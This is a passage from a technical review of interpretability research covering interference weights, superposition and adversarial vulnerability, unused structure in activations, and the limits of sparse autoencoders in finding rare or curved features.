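Overlap also creates connections between features. A layer with overlapping input features and overlapping output features can't set each connection separately, because the effective weight from feature i to feature j, called a virtual weight, is a product of matrices that all the other connections share. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies the connections that result from this constraint.

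They reused the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses its input x to h = Wx and then approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In their version, 100 features, each active 2% of the time, pass through 20 dimensions. The virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW. The task needs only the 100 entries that connect each feature to itself, so the other 9,900 should ideally be zero. But if every feature has unit length, the bound above puts the sum of the squares of those 9,900 entries at 400 or more, compared with 100 for the useful connections.

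Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of an interference weight. The first defines interference as the difference between the actual weights, U, and the ideal weights, which are roughly those training would reach if it could set every connection directly, without the bottleneck. The second removes a single virtual weight and measures the change in the network's loss. The weight is real if the loss rises and interference otherwise.

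These definitions can disagree. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the actual weight is 0.8, because the bottleneck has shrunk it. Comparison with the ideal counts the −0.2 difference as interference. The loss test counts the whole weight as real, because the network does worse without it. Both methods take a lot of computation, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features, and large models may need billions of features, according to the note.

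They then trained a second network with a different seed and plotted its weights against those of the first. The useful weights were clearly positive in both. The interference weights were independent, so a large one in the first network did not predict the weight of the same connection in the second. They had stopped training these networks early because the result looked more like what they had seen in real models. In fully trained networks, the useful weights matched perfectly. The interference weights were more structured but still did not match.

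This suggests retraining with a new seed as a more general test for noise, but the toy model also shows how the test can fail. The task determines the useful connections, while many arrangements of the overlaps may be about equally good, so each run can settle on a different one. If one arrangement is clearly best, all runs may find it. Olah and colleagues had this problem when they designed a harder task, where some settings led both networks to the same arrangement and so to similar interference weights.

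In the harder task, the network had to compute a random sparse circuit among 128 features, represented in 16 dimensions, instead of returning its input. The useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in language models. Size alone therefore does not identify interference, and discarding the small weights removes part of the circuit.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rebuilt this network from the description in the note. They could match the original behavior consistently only when they froze the matrix that compresses the input, so in their version training could not choose the input directions. The loss test removes one weight at a time, so it misses the effect of removing many together. To address this, they learned a ranking of all the weights by training with randomly chosen budgets k, so that keeping the top k weights gives a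 low loss for any k. Removing the lowest-ranked weights together brought the loss below that of the intact network, so in this toy setting, at least, those weights are harmful as a group.

### Interference weights in a trained transformer

Unlike a toy task, a language model has no known answer. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer they trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and it passes information through 256 dimensions. They expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores. To get the features, they trained a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input.

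The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has just read "IN" and should predict "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Each of the three paths through the network gives its highest score to a wrong token (" Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"). The model still predicts "E" because that token scores fairly high on all three paths.

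The connection from "IN" to "utions" runs between two tokens, so finding its endpoints didn't require an SAE or transcoder, and the connection can't be an artifact of dictionary learning. Turner and colleagues attribute it to 4,096 tokens sharing 256 dimensions, since there would be no reason for training to make the weight large if it could be set independently of the others.

They score weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that feeds the score of one output token, it is

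effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is how active the source is and p is the probability that the model gives the target token. Suppose the source is fully active on 1% of tokens. A weight of 2 toward a token with p = 0.000001 then has an effectiveness of about 0.00000002. A weight of 1 toward a token with p = 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.0008, which is 40,000 times as much from a weight half the size. In the real model, the effectiveness of "IN" → "utions" is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top and "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

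Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when one removes the weight, which is the same loss test as in the toy model. For a weight that feeds an output score directly, the change on a token where the source is fully active is

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−w))) + w if the target is the correct next token

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−w))) otherwise

For "IN" → "utions", the target is never correct, so only the second line applies. Since w is positive, the logarithm is negative, and removing the weight always lowers the loss. But with w = 2 and p = 0.000001, the loss falls by less than a millionth of a nat, the unit of loss based on natural logarithms. This may be why training left the weight in place.

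Turner and colleagues removed weights across the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats from a baseline of 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The model was much worse when only 1% of the weights remained, which is about as many as the original model had parameters.

The helpfulness measurements suggest that the 70% are not all noise. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, each tested on a billion tokens, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect at all, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful on average. The helpful weights contributed about 13 times as much in total as the harmful ones took away. Many of the prunable weights are thus slightly helpful, but removing them does little harm because their contributions are tiny. About 2.4% of all weights would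 supply 90% of the total helpfulness, but keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters.

The measurements also show no clean split between effective and ineffective weights. For the weights from "IN", effectiveness spreads over ten orders of magnitude, with a single peak rather than two. Among the sampled weights, the least effective have a helpfulness close to zero and the most effective are all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights mix in between. For example, one feature that responds to the endings of French words has its largest weights toward Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those down the list, but other harmful weights stay near the top. Any cutoff between "real" and "interference" is therefore a choice, which mostly affects how the weights in the middle are classified.

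The model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Longer training might have removed some harmful weights, though in the toy model interference weights survived training to convergence. The count of helpful weights also depends on the list of features. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better list would allow a much sparser description, and they note that some of their transcoder's features mix several meanings. These limitations don't affect the "utions" example.

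### Are they "essentially noise"?

Olah and colleagues call interference weights "essentially noise" because they make no sense as part of a circuit and, loosely speaking, the model does not "want" them. In the same note, they mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. If the hypothesis is right, weights that are noise on ordinary inputs also make the network vulnerable to adversarial ones. Olah and colleagues are not fully convinced that alignment researchers can ignore interference weights.

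In the example with 1,000 dimensions, 50 randomly chosen active features gave a silent feature a reading with a spread of 0.22. If an adversary targets that feature by activating the 50 features that overlap most with it, their average overlap is about 0.09 and the reading is about 4.6, nine times the threshold. An adversary can also reach the threshold with tiny changes to many features. About 5,000 features overlap positively with the target, by 0.025 on average, so raising each of them by just 0.004 adds 5,000 × 0.025 × 0.004 = 0.5. Ordinary texts almost never line features up like this, so preventing it would barely reduce the training loss. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe the attack in these terms and add that it can compound from layer to layer.

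In tests on toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, making the features sparser increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack. The exception was a dip in vulnerability where features paired up in opposite directions. Training on adversarial examples made the networks more robust and reduced their superposition.

The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct because nobody can measure superposition in it. Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a stand-in and found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust models more accurately. A strong attack also raised the average number of active SAE features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack worked by activating many interfering features. But a lower SAE error could have other causes, which is a recurring problem with inferring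 anything about a network from a residual.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best possible attack on a small linear network from the overlaps between its class directions. The calculated attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the attacks that a standard search algorithm found, compared with 0 for random perturbations.

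Adversarial attacks often work on networks other than the one they were designed for, which would be strange if every network had its own independent interference. Stevinson and colleagues also found that the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike, and they attribute these arrangements to correlations in the training data. The features in the toy networks of Olah and colleagues were independent, so training could arrange them differently each time. Interference may be much more reproducible in models trained on similar data with strongly correlated features, and disagreement between seeds would then be a poor way to recognize it.

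Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not necessary. The link between superposition and robust training looks less clear. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy networks by dropping features. With 30 strong and 70 weak features, the robust network dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. However, the experiment's design made this almost inevitable. By the paper's recipe, the typical input length is about 0.9 when a tenth of the features are active. The attack could move an input by a tenth of that length, or about 0.09, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attack of that size would overwhelm the weak features even if they did not interfere with anything.

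*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number of features a network uses from how evenly an SAE spreads its activity over its directions. On simple tasks with a large enough network, adversarial training increased that number while making the network more robust, but on harder tasks or with smaller networks, the number fell. The increase contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis, in which more superposition always means more vulnerability, but is consistent with a weaker version, in which the amount of overlap matters less than which features overlap. Gorton and Lewis had seen a hint of this, since their robust toy networks were often harder to attack than their level of superposition predicted.

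Most of this evidence concerns overlapping features and does not isolate the individual weights that Turner and colleagues measured. A direct test would remove the ineffective and harmful weights from a model like theirs and then attack it. If the attacks became much harder, the removed weights would have been part of how the network responds to unusual inputs, even though removing them barely changes the loss on ordinary text. The loss test can't detect this because it averages over the training distribution. A weight like "IN" → "utions" looks like noise in that average because competing scores nearly always outweigh it, but an adversary would look for inputs where they don't.

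## Structure the network carries but does not use

A weight like "IN" → "utions" can stay in a network because it almost never matters on ordinary text. Parts of an activation can similarly go unused. If a residual consisted only of unused parts, it would be reasonable to call it noise, because the network's behavior would not depend on it. But it is easier to show that something is in an activation than to show that the network does not use it.

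### Present, readable and used

A tiny network can square the numbers 0 to 3 using three hidden neurons, ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). Its output layer computes the first plus twice the second plus twice the third.

| x | Activation | Output | Part that the output layer ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.89, −0.22, −0.22) |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | (1.56, 0.11, −0.89) |
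| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | (2, 0, −1) |

The output is the dot product of the activation with (1, 2, 2), so it depends only on the component along that direction. The last column shows the remainder after subtracting that component. Deleting this remainder would not change any output, yet it makes up 5/14 (36%) of the activation's squared length at x = 3 and 8/9 at x = 1.

The last column still contains the number x, in the sense that it differs for each x. Researchers train small models called probes to predict a property from activations, and a very simple probe would work here, since thresholds of 0.5, 1.2 and 1.8 on the first entry recover x exactly. But the network does not use this part, because changing it does not change the output.

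Whether a structure in the activations is readable is independent of whether the network uses it. The pseudorandom signs r(t) from the earlier example are unreadable without the key, but the network uses them if a later layer decodes a message from them.

Whether a property counts as readable depends on which probes are allowed, as with usable information. *Pareto Probing* (2020) warns that a very complex probe may learn the task by itself, so its accuracy would reveal little about the activations. The paper therefore weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Another safeguard, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control version. Neither safeguard tests whether the network uses the property. On the scale of claims that Shi and colleagues propose, a successful probe ranks near the bottom, while the strongest claims require changing the feature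 and measuring the effect on the network's behavior.

### What "unused" has to specify

Suppose p is the part of the activation in question, D is a set of inputs and p′ is a replacement for p. One can then measure

U = average over inputs in D of KL(original output ‖ output with p′ in place of p)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The part p is unused on D, under this replacement, if U is close to zero.

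The result can depend on what replaces the part being tested. Suppose one entry of the activation is always 5, and a later layer relies on it as a constant offset. Swapping in the entry's value from another input gives 5 again, so U is zero, but setting the entry to zero could ruin the output. Swapping tests whether the network uses the variation in a part, while zeroing tests whether it uses the part at all. Zeroing can also damage the output simply because it creates an activation that the network never normally produces. Since the FVU concerns variation around the mean, swapping is usually the more relevant test for a residual.

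Part of an activation can be unused because it lies where no later layer reads, like the last column of the table. Changing that part by any amount does not affect the network's output.

Alternatively, a later layer may read the part without affecting the output. In the example with 10,050 features, a silent feature with a reading of 0.3 falls below the threshold of 0.5, so the next layer turns it into zero. Only changes that keep the reading below the threshold are harmless, so a test with small perturbations could wrongly suggest that the direction never matters. Effects can also cancel at the end. For example, raising every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

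A network can contain structure that is never active on ordinary inputs, such as a neuron that fires only on a code word. If D does not include the code word, removing the neuron gives U = 0. The neuron also adds nothing to the activations on D, so it can't be part of a residual measured there. The neuron still matters for claims about the whole network, especially if an adversary might find the code word.

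Testing through a dictionary adds another complication, because the removed direction may not be the network's own. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. For each feature, Bal found the closest dictionary direction and removed it. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched directions never fired when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a degraded SAE, the same was true of 17, including some that matched their feature's direction almost perfectly.

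Some of these failures come from pairs of features that point in opposite directions. If the comparison ignores sign, one dictionary direction can match both features, but it fires for only one because SAE coefficients are never negative. Ablating that direction has exactly zero effect for the other feature, although adding or subtracting it does change that feature's output. An ablation with no effect may therefore reflect a fault in the dictionary, even if the network uses the feature. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal found 1 inert match among 7, which is too few to estimate a rate.

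### Where unused structure comes from

The squaring network is a smaller version of an example in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025). In that example, ten neurons approximate x², so one direction matters and the other nine are by-products of the computation. Chughtai and Bushnaq then imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. Each function takes up a ten-dimensional region, the regions overlap, and later layers may need only one direction from each. The by-products would still look meaningful, because many of the texts that most strongly activate an unused direction would probably relate to the function that produced it.

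Structure can also come from the data. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a network that receives two numbers and treats them as independent, although the pairs in its data always lie on a complicated curve. The curve appears in the activations because they are transformations of the inputs. This case is awkward for the definition of U because the network uses both numbers but not the relation between them. The relation cannot be removed as a separate component, and replacing one of the numbers would change the output because the network uses that number, even though it does not use the relation.

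Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that their task does not need. They trained small sentence encoders, mostly recurrent networks, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then trained probes to classify new sentences as past or present tense from the encoders' representations. The table shows the results for one recurrent network; guessing would score 50%.

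| Word vectors at the start of training | Trained on mixed tenses | Trained on the past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on other text | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Whether the task required tense made almost no difference to how well the probe could detect it. The probe succeeded mostly because the pretrained word vectors contained information about tense, which passed through the network. Some information about tense remained even when the word vectors were random.

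Ravichander and colleagues gave a network an artificial task, comparing the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance. When they made the network's representation smaller, the probe's accuracy fell but accuracy on the main task stayed the same. Spare capacity therefore seems to let a network retain properties that are irrelevant to its task.

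These experiments show that networks encode properties they don't need, which is slightly weaker than showing that they don't use them. An encoder that never needed tense might still use it, and the probes could not detect that. Language models may also carry less useless information, because many more regularities help in predicting the next word than in making a three-way decision about two sentences.

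A third source is the random initial weights. If some weights write only into a direction that nothing reads, the loss does not depend on them, so their gradient is zero. Weight decay still shrinks them. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, an optimizer such as AdamW multiplies each of these weights by 0.9999 at every step. About 37% of the initial value remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. Traces of the initialization should therefore be most visible after short training or weak decay.

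Random weights can produce structured activations without any training. If x = Σ f_i w_i, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = Σ f_i (W w_i), which has the same features with the same strengths along new directions, so a sparse sum stays sparse. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument, along with experiments on small random networks, to explain the surprising result in its title for language models.

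Heap et al. (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of both the trained and the randomized models. A language model described what activates each of 100 sampled directions per SAE, and they scored how well each description identified the activating tokens. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the randomized networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and their reconstruction metrics were also similar. The scores fell to near chance when each token's vector was replaced with new random numbers at every occurrence. The structure the SAEs found in the randomized networks therefore seems to come largely from the tokens themselves.

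The directions did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. In the randomized networks, a direction tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in the trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties.

In chess, by contrast, Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data, whereas many words and concepts are rare in text. If so, random weights can only pass on sparse structure already in the input.

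None of this shows how much of a trained network's activations is unused, since a trained language model certainly needs information about which token it is processing. The evidence for leftovers from the initialization is even weaker. When Heap and colleagues used Pythia's actual starting weights, the results were less like those of the trained models than when they used re-randomized weights. They suspect the size of the weights matters. Finding leftovers would require comparing an unused part of the trained network with what the same network's starting weights produce.

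### A large part of the variance can have little effect

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that networks carry structure they don't use. Its end-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the network's output rather than to reconstruct the activation. During training, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, the rest of the network runs frozen, and the loss measures how far the new output distribution is from the original. One variant also penalizes differences in later layers' activations, to discourage reconstructions that produce the same output through very different computations.

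In GPT-2 small, ordinary SAEs needed more than twice as many active directions per token as the variant with the extra penalty to preserve the output equally well. At layer 6, for example, an ordinary SAE averaged 69 active directions and raised the network's loss by 0.145, while the variant averaged 37 and raised it by 0.125.

At layer 10, the ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 directions where this variant had 2. The directions in the cluster had no common subject, but they all pointed partly away from the direction along which the activations vary most. The variant reconstructed the activations' component along this direction poorly, with a correlation of only 0.26 to the true value after the first token. To test whether this component affected the output, Braun and colleagues replaced it at every position except the first with the component from another text. The output changed by a KL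 divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions with the most variance.

The ordinary SAE had thus devoted hundreds of directions to a region shaped largely by something the network barely used. However, because the replacement values came from other texts, the test shows only that the network hardly uses the variation after the first position. A constant value could still matter. The test also leaves out the first position, where the activations have enormous values along this direction that probably account for much of its variance.

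An ordinary SAE may therefore capture structure that the network doesn't use and leave structure that it does use in the residual. The network must use some of the residual at layer 6, because the loss rose by 0.145 without it, though errors that the SAE itself adds could account for part of the rise.

In a larger study of how Claude models represent particular concepts, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) assigned a direction to each token in the vocabulary. On average over 1,000 texts, moving an activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens and use "J-space" for the activations that a small number of its directions can express.

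To get a vector for a concept such as rugby, researchers recorded the activation just before Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into the best-fitting sum of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The sum accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

They then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport and name it. Before it answered, they tried to swap the sport it had chosen for another, using either the lens directions, the J-space part of the concept vectors or the remainder. They scaled every change to the same size so that the remainder's length would not put it at a disadvantage. A swap counted as a success if the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers.

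| What they swapped | New concept in the top five |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The remainder of a concept vector had no effect when the relevant lens coordinates were also held at their original values. So about 93% of the variance in the vector seems to play no direct part in naming the concept.

The network does use the remainder in some other tasks. On questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, compared with 61% for the J-space part. The remainder's effect also ran mostly through the J-space, falling to 6% when the lens coordinates were held fixed.

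In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped the lens direction for Spanish with the one for French. The model said the language was French when asked to name it, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It must have kept the information it needed for writing Spanish outside the swapped direction. It could also break lines at the right width while its J-space contained no character count. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that much of the model's routine processing does not depend on the J-space.

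The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers. The researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete. They chose its directions for their effect on the words a model produces, which gives it some built-in advantage in tests of naming. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated the naming test on three models, with success rates of 69%, 80% and 98%, compared with 59% to 88% in the original. These results support the claim that lens directions control what models name, but they are not evidence that the rest of the activations are unused.

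### Can the activations alone show what is used?

Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that methods that look only at the activations of one layer will tend to find "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model". In the squaring network, we can tell that (1, 2, 2) is special from the output weights, but not from the four activation vectors alone.

The argument also covers structure that the network uses but organizes differently from an SAE. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read color and shape separately. The SAE's sparsity penalty would favor four directions, one for each combination, because only one would be active at a time, whereas separate directions for color and shape would require two. The sparser description is wrong here, and a different sparsity penalty would probably not help.

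Several readers replied that once researchers find a feature, they can check it by changing it and seeing whether the output responds as expected. One pointed out that gradients recover the right direction in the x² example. The gradient of the output with respect to the activation is a multiple of the output weights, so in the squaring network it is (1, 2, 2) for every input. Others thought a decomposition into concepts people understand would be valuable even if the network combines them differently.

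Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that raw neuron activations would pass most of these defenses too. These activations represent everything the network represents, without any reconstruction error, and one could in principle work out the rest from later layers. But that is the hard part, and if a method needs the later layers to find the features, one layer's activations are not enough. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that their argument does not prove that activation-based methods must fail. They also doubt that existing alternatives, including end-to-end SAEs and methods that decompose several layers at once, are sufficient. A network could rotate the curve from one layer to the next, and a method trained on both layers would still find it.

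Their argument is strongest as a warning about how researchers find features. For an existing residual, the readers' reply is mostly adequate, since one can replace it with a residual from another input and measure U. This would show whether the network uses the variation in the residual, but not which features the residual contains.

### Idle-looking parts that had a job

A transformer computes its token scores with an "unembedding" matrix, and some directions in the final activation barely affect any score. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the 5% of directions with the least effect in Meta's LLaMa2 models and called the signals there "dark". Some layers write strongly into these directions. Cancedda tested one possible explanation, that these layers are useless and training diverted their output to where it could do no harm.

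If the network did not use its dark signals, removing them should hardly change the loss. But when Cancedda removed them after an early layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, predictions on 405 English texts became much worse, and worse than when random directions were removed. Dark signals turned out to support attention sinks. In a transformer, each attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the current and earlier tokens, even when none of them holds anything useful to it. Heads send the surplus to the marker at the start of the text, which acts as the sink. An early layer gives that marker a very large, almost entirely dark vector, which attracts this attention.

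Filtering only the first token produced the same sharp dependence on the dark directions. Swapping components between texts did not produce this dependence, and it leaves the first token unchanged because every text begins with the same one. When Cancedda kept the dark signals intact and removed a quarter of the other directions after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

The direction in GPT-2 small that seemed idle after the first position may be a similar case. Braun and colleagues found that it is almost exactly the direction of the outlier at the first position, where the SAE that did not accurately reconstruct it elsewhere did so with a correlation of 0.996. A direction can therefore be essential at one position even if it is unused at a thousand others. The set D has to specify positions as well as texts, because an average over all positions can hide the direction's use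 at one of them.

Entropy neurons are a clearer case of a network using a part of its activations that the unembedding matrix maps to almost nothing. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied these last-layer neurons, which have large output weights but little direct effect on the token scores. In GPT-2 small, the final activation has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen of them have almost no effect on the scores through the unembedding matrix. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. Weight decay would normally shrink weights that do nothing, so Stolfo and colleagues suspected that the neurons had some other effect.

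The effect comes from layer normalization, which subtracts the activation's mean and divides by its spread just before the unembedding. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the activation gains a component that the unembedding ignores but that doubles the spread, the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities become 51%, 31% and 19%, so the model is less confident, though the ranking is the same.

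To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalization's divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much, and in some cases most, of the effect. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

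The neurons therefore count as unused if one looks only at the unembedding weights or the top-scoring token, but as used if one measures the full output distribution. They affect the model's loss when it is confidently wrong. In passages of repeated text, for example, they lower its confidence that the repetition will continue. A dictionary that left their contribution in its residual would shorten the final activation and make the model overconfident, even though the missing part has little direct effect on the logits.

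## Structure too rare or too complex for the method to find

A dictionary can also leave out something the network uses. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 34 million directions on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet can list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the team found directions for only about 60% of the boroughs.

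The other boroughs were outside the dictionary's resolution, the range of structure it can detect. An SAE's resolution depends on the width of its dictionary, the number of coefficients kept per token, the amount of training data and the assumed shape of features. An SAE assumes that each feature is a single direction and that few features are active at once. It can therefore miss features that are rare, features that curve through several dimensions, and components that take many directions to describe.

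### Rare features

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn describe how dictionary learning can miss rare features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A dictionary with 13 million features had some for neighborhoods of San Francisco, but Claude's knowledge also covers small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighborhood has a hundred such places, a complete dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features, each for something rarer. Olah and Jermyn compare these missing features to dark matter, which astronomers inferred from its influence but could not observe. They think rare features may be the vast majority, though each one matters less because it seldom occurs. Unless dictionary learning becomes far more efficient, features below some frequency may be practically impossible to find.

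This argument assumes that each concept the model represents has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues point out that two features, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", would together specify New York City. If the model represents coffee shops by such combinations, a dictionary without a coffee-shop direction could still reconstruct the activation in full.

There is better evidence that dictionaries learn features roughly in order of frequency. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 one-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which ones had their own direction in dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million directions. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live directions, meaning those that fired at least once in 10 million tokens. The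 largest dictionary had only about 12 million live directions, so its threshold was a little rarer than one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live directions to have an even chance. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, so the experiment can't show whether rarity limits what Sonnet represents or only what the dictionaries find.

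The amount of training data also limits what the method can find. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, with 16 million directions, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, in which a one-in-a-billion concept would occur about 40 times. Their procedure also treats a direction as dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens, and trains it to fit whatever the other directions missed. A direction for a concept much rarer than that could be repurposed between occurrences. They found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge on GPT-4 grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65. At that rate, a dictionary 100 times as wide would train on about 20 times as many tokens, or a fifth as many per direction. They note that this trend must eventually break, because the training signal for each direction would otherwise approach zero.

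Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use a simple model to explain why features are learned in order of frequency. Suppose feature i is present with strength 1 in a fraction p_i of the tokens and absent otherwise. Without a direction for it, the squared error is 1 each time it occurs. With one direction, the error is zero and only a sparsity penalty λ remains. The direction therefore lowers the average loss by p_i(1 − λ), so the loss is lowest when M directions represent the M most common features.

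If the frequencies follow a power law, p_i ∝ i^−(1+α), the squared error that remains is the sum of p_i over all i > M, which is proportional to M^−α. This reproduces the power laws that SAEs show in practice. How much of the activation the missing features account for depends heavily on α:

| α | Variance left by 1 million directions | Variance left by 100 million directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08% | 0.008% |
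| 0.2 | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 15% |

Rare features can fill a large residual only if α is small, and in that case making the dictionary 100 times wider barely helps.

Nobody knows α for a real model. Michaud and colleagues speculate that it may match the exponents of language models' scaling laws, which range from 0.07 to 0.34. They also measured how often directions in Gemma Scope dictionaries fire. The frequency of the i-th most common direction fell as about i^−0.57 in one dictionary and i^−0.74 in another, which they read as an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula for the frequency is i^−(1+α), which would make α negative. The measured directions, ranked 100 to 10,000, may not follow the assumed law.

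### Curved features

Some properties vary in more than strength. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as ages, temperatures, colors and days of the week. The days form a loop and the colors form a curved surface. Researchers call these shapes feature manifolds. The network seems to use them, because moving an activation from "Wednesday" toward "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly.

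A circle is an example of such a shape. An SAE can rebuild every point on it exactly with four directions (up, down, left and right) if it may use two coefficients per point. If it may use only one, the FVU is 0.18 with four evenly spaced directions, 0.05 with eight and 0.006 with 24. The FVU keeps falling roughly as the inverse square of the number of directions, although the circle lies in only two dimensions.

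Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients instead of a fixed number of nonzero ones. These SAEs also covered the circle with more and more directions, each active on a short arc, and the loss fell slightly each time because the extra directions reduced the penalty. With four directions, the coefficients for a point at 45° add up to 1.41, but a direction pointing straight at it needs a coefficient of only 1.

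This "tiling" matters because directions used on a common curve are not available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues adapted an earlier model of how neural networks allocate their capacity. Suppose feature i receives m_i directions and the loss on it falls as m_i^−β. Training then has to minimize

Σ p_i · m_i^−β, subject to Σ m_i = M

At the best allocation, an extra direction would help equally whichever feature received it, so p_i · m_i^−(1+β) is the same for all features. Therefore m_i is proportional to i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). The outcome depends on whether α or β is larger.

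If β is larger than α, extra directions on a curve soon stop helping. The number of features found grows in proportion to M, and the loss falls as M^−α, as it does without curves. If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary however wide it gets. The number of features found then grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary ten times as wide yields five times as many features, and the most common feature uses about a third of all directions.

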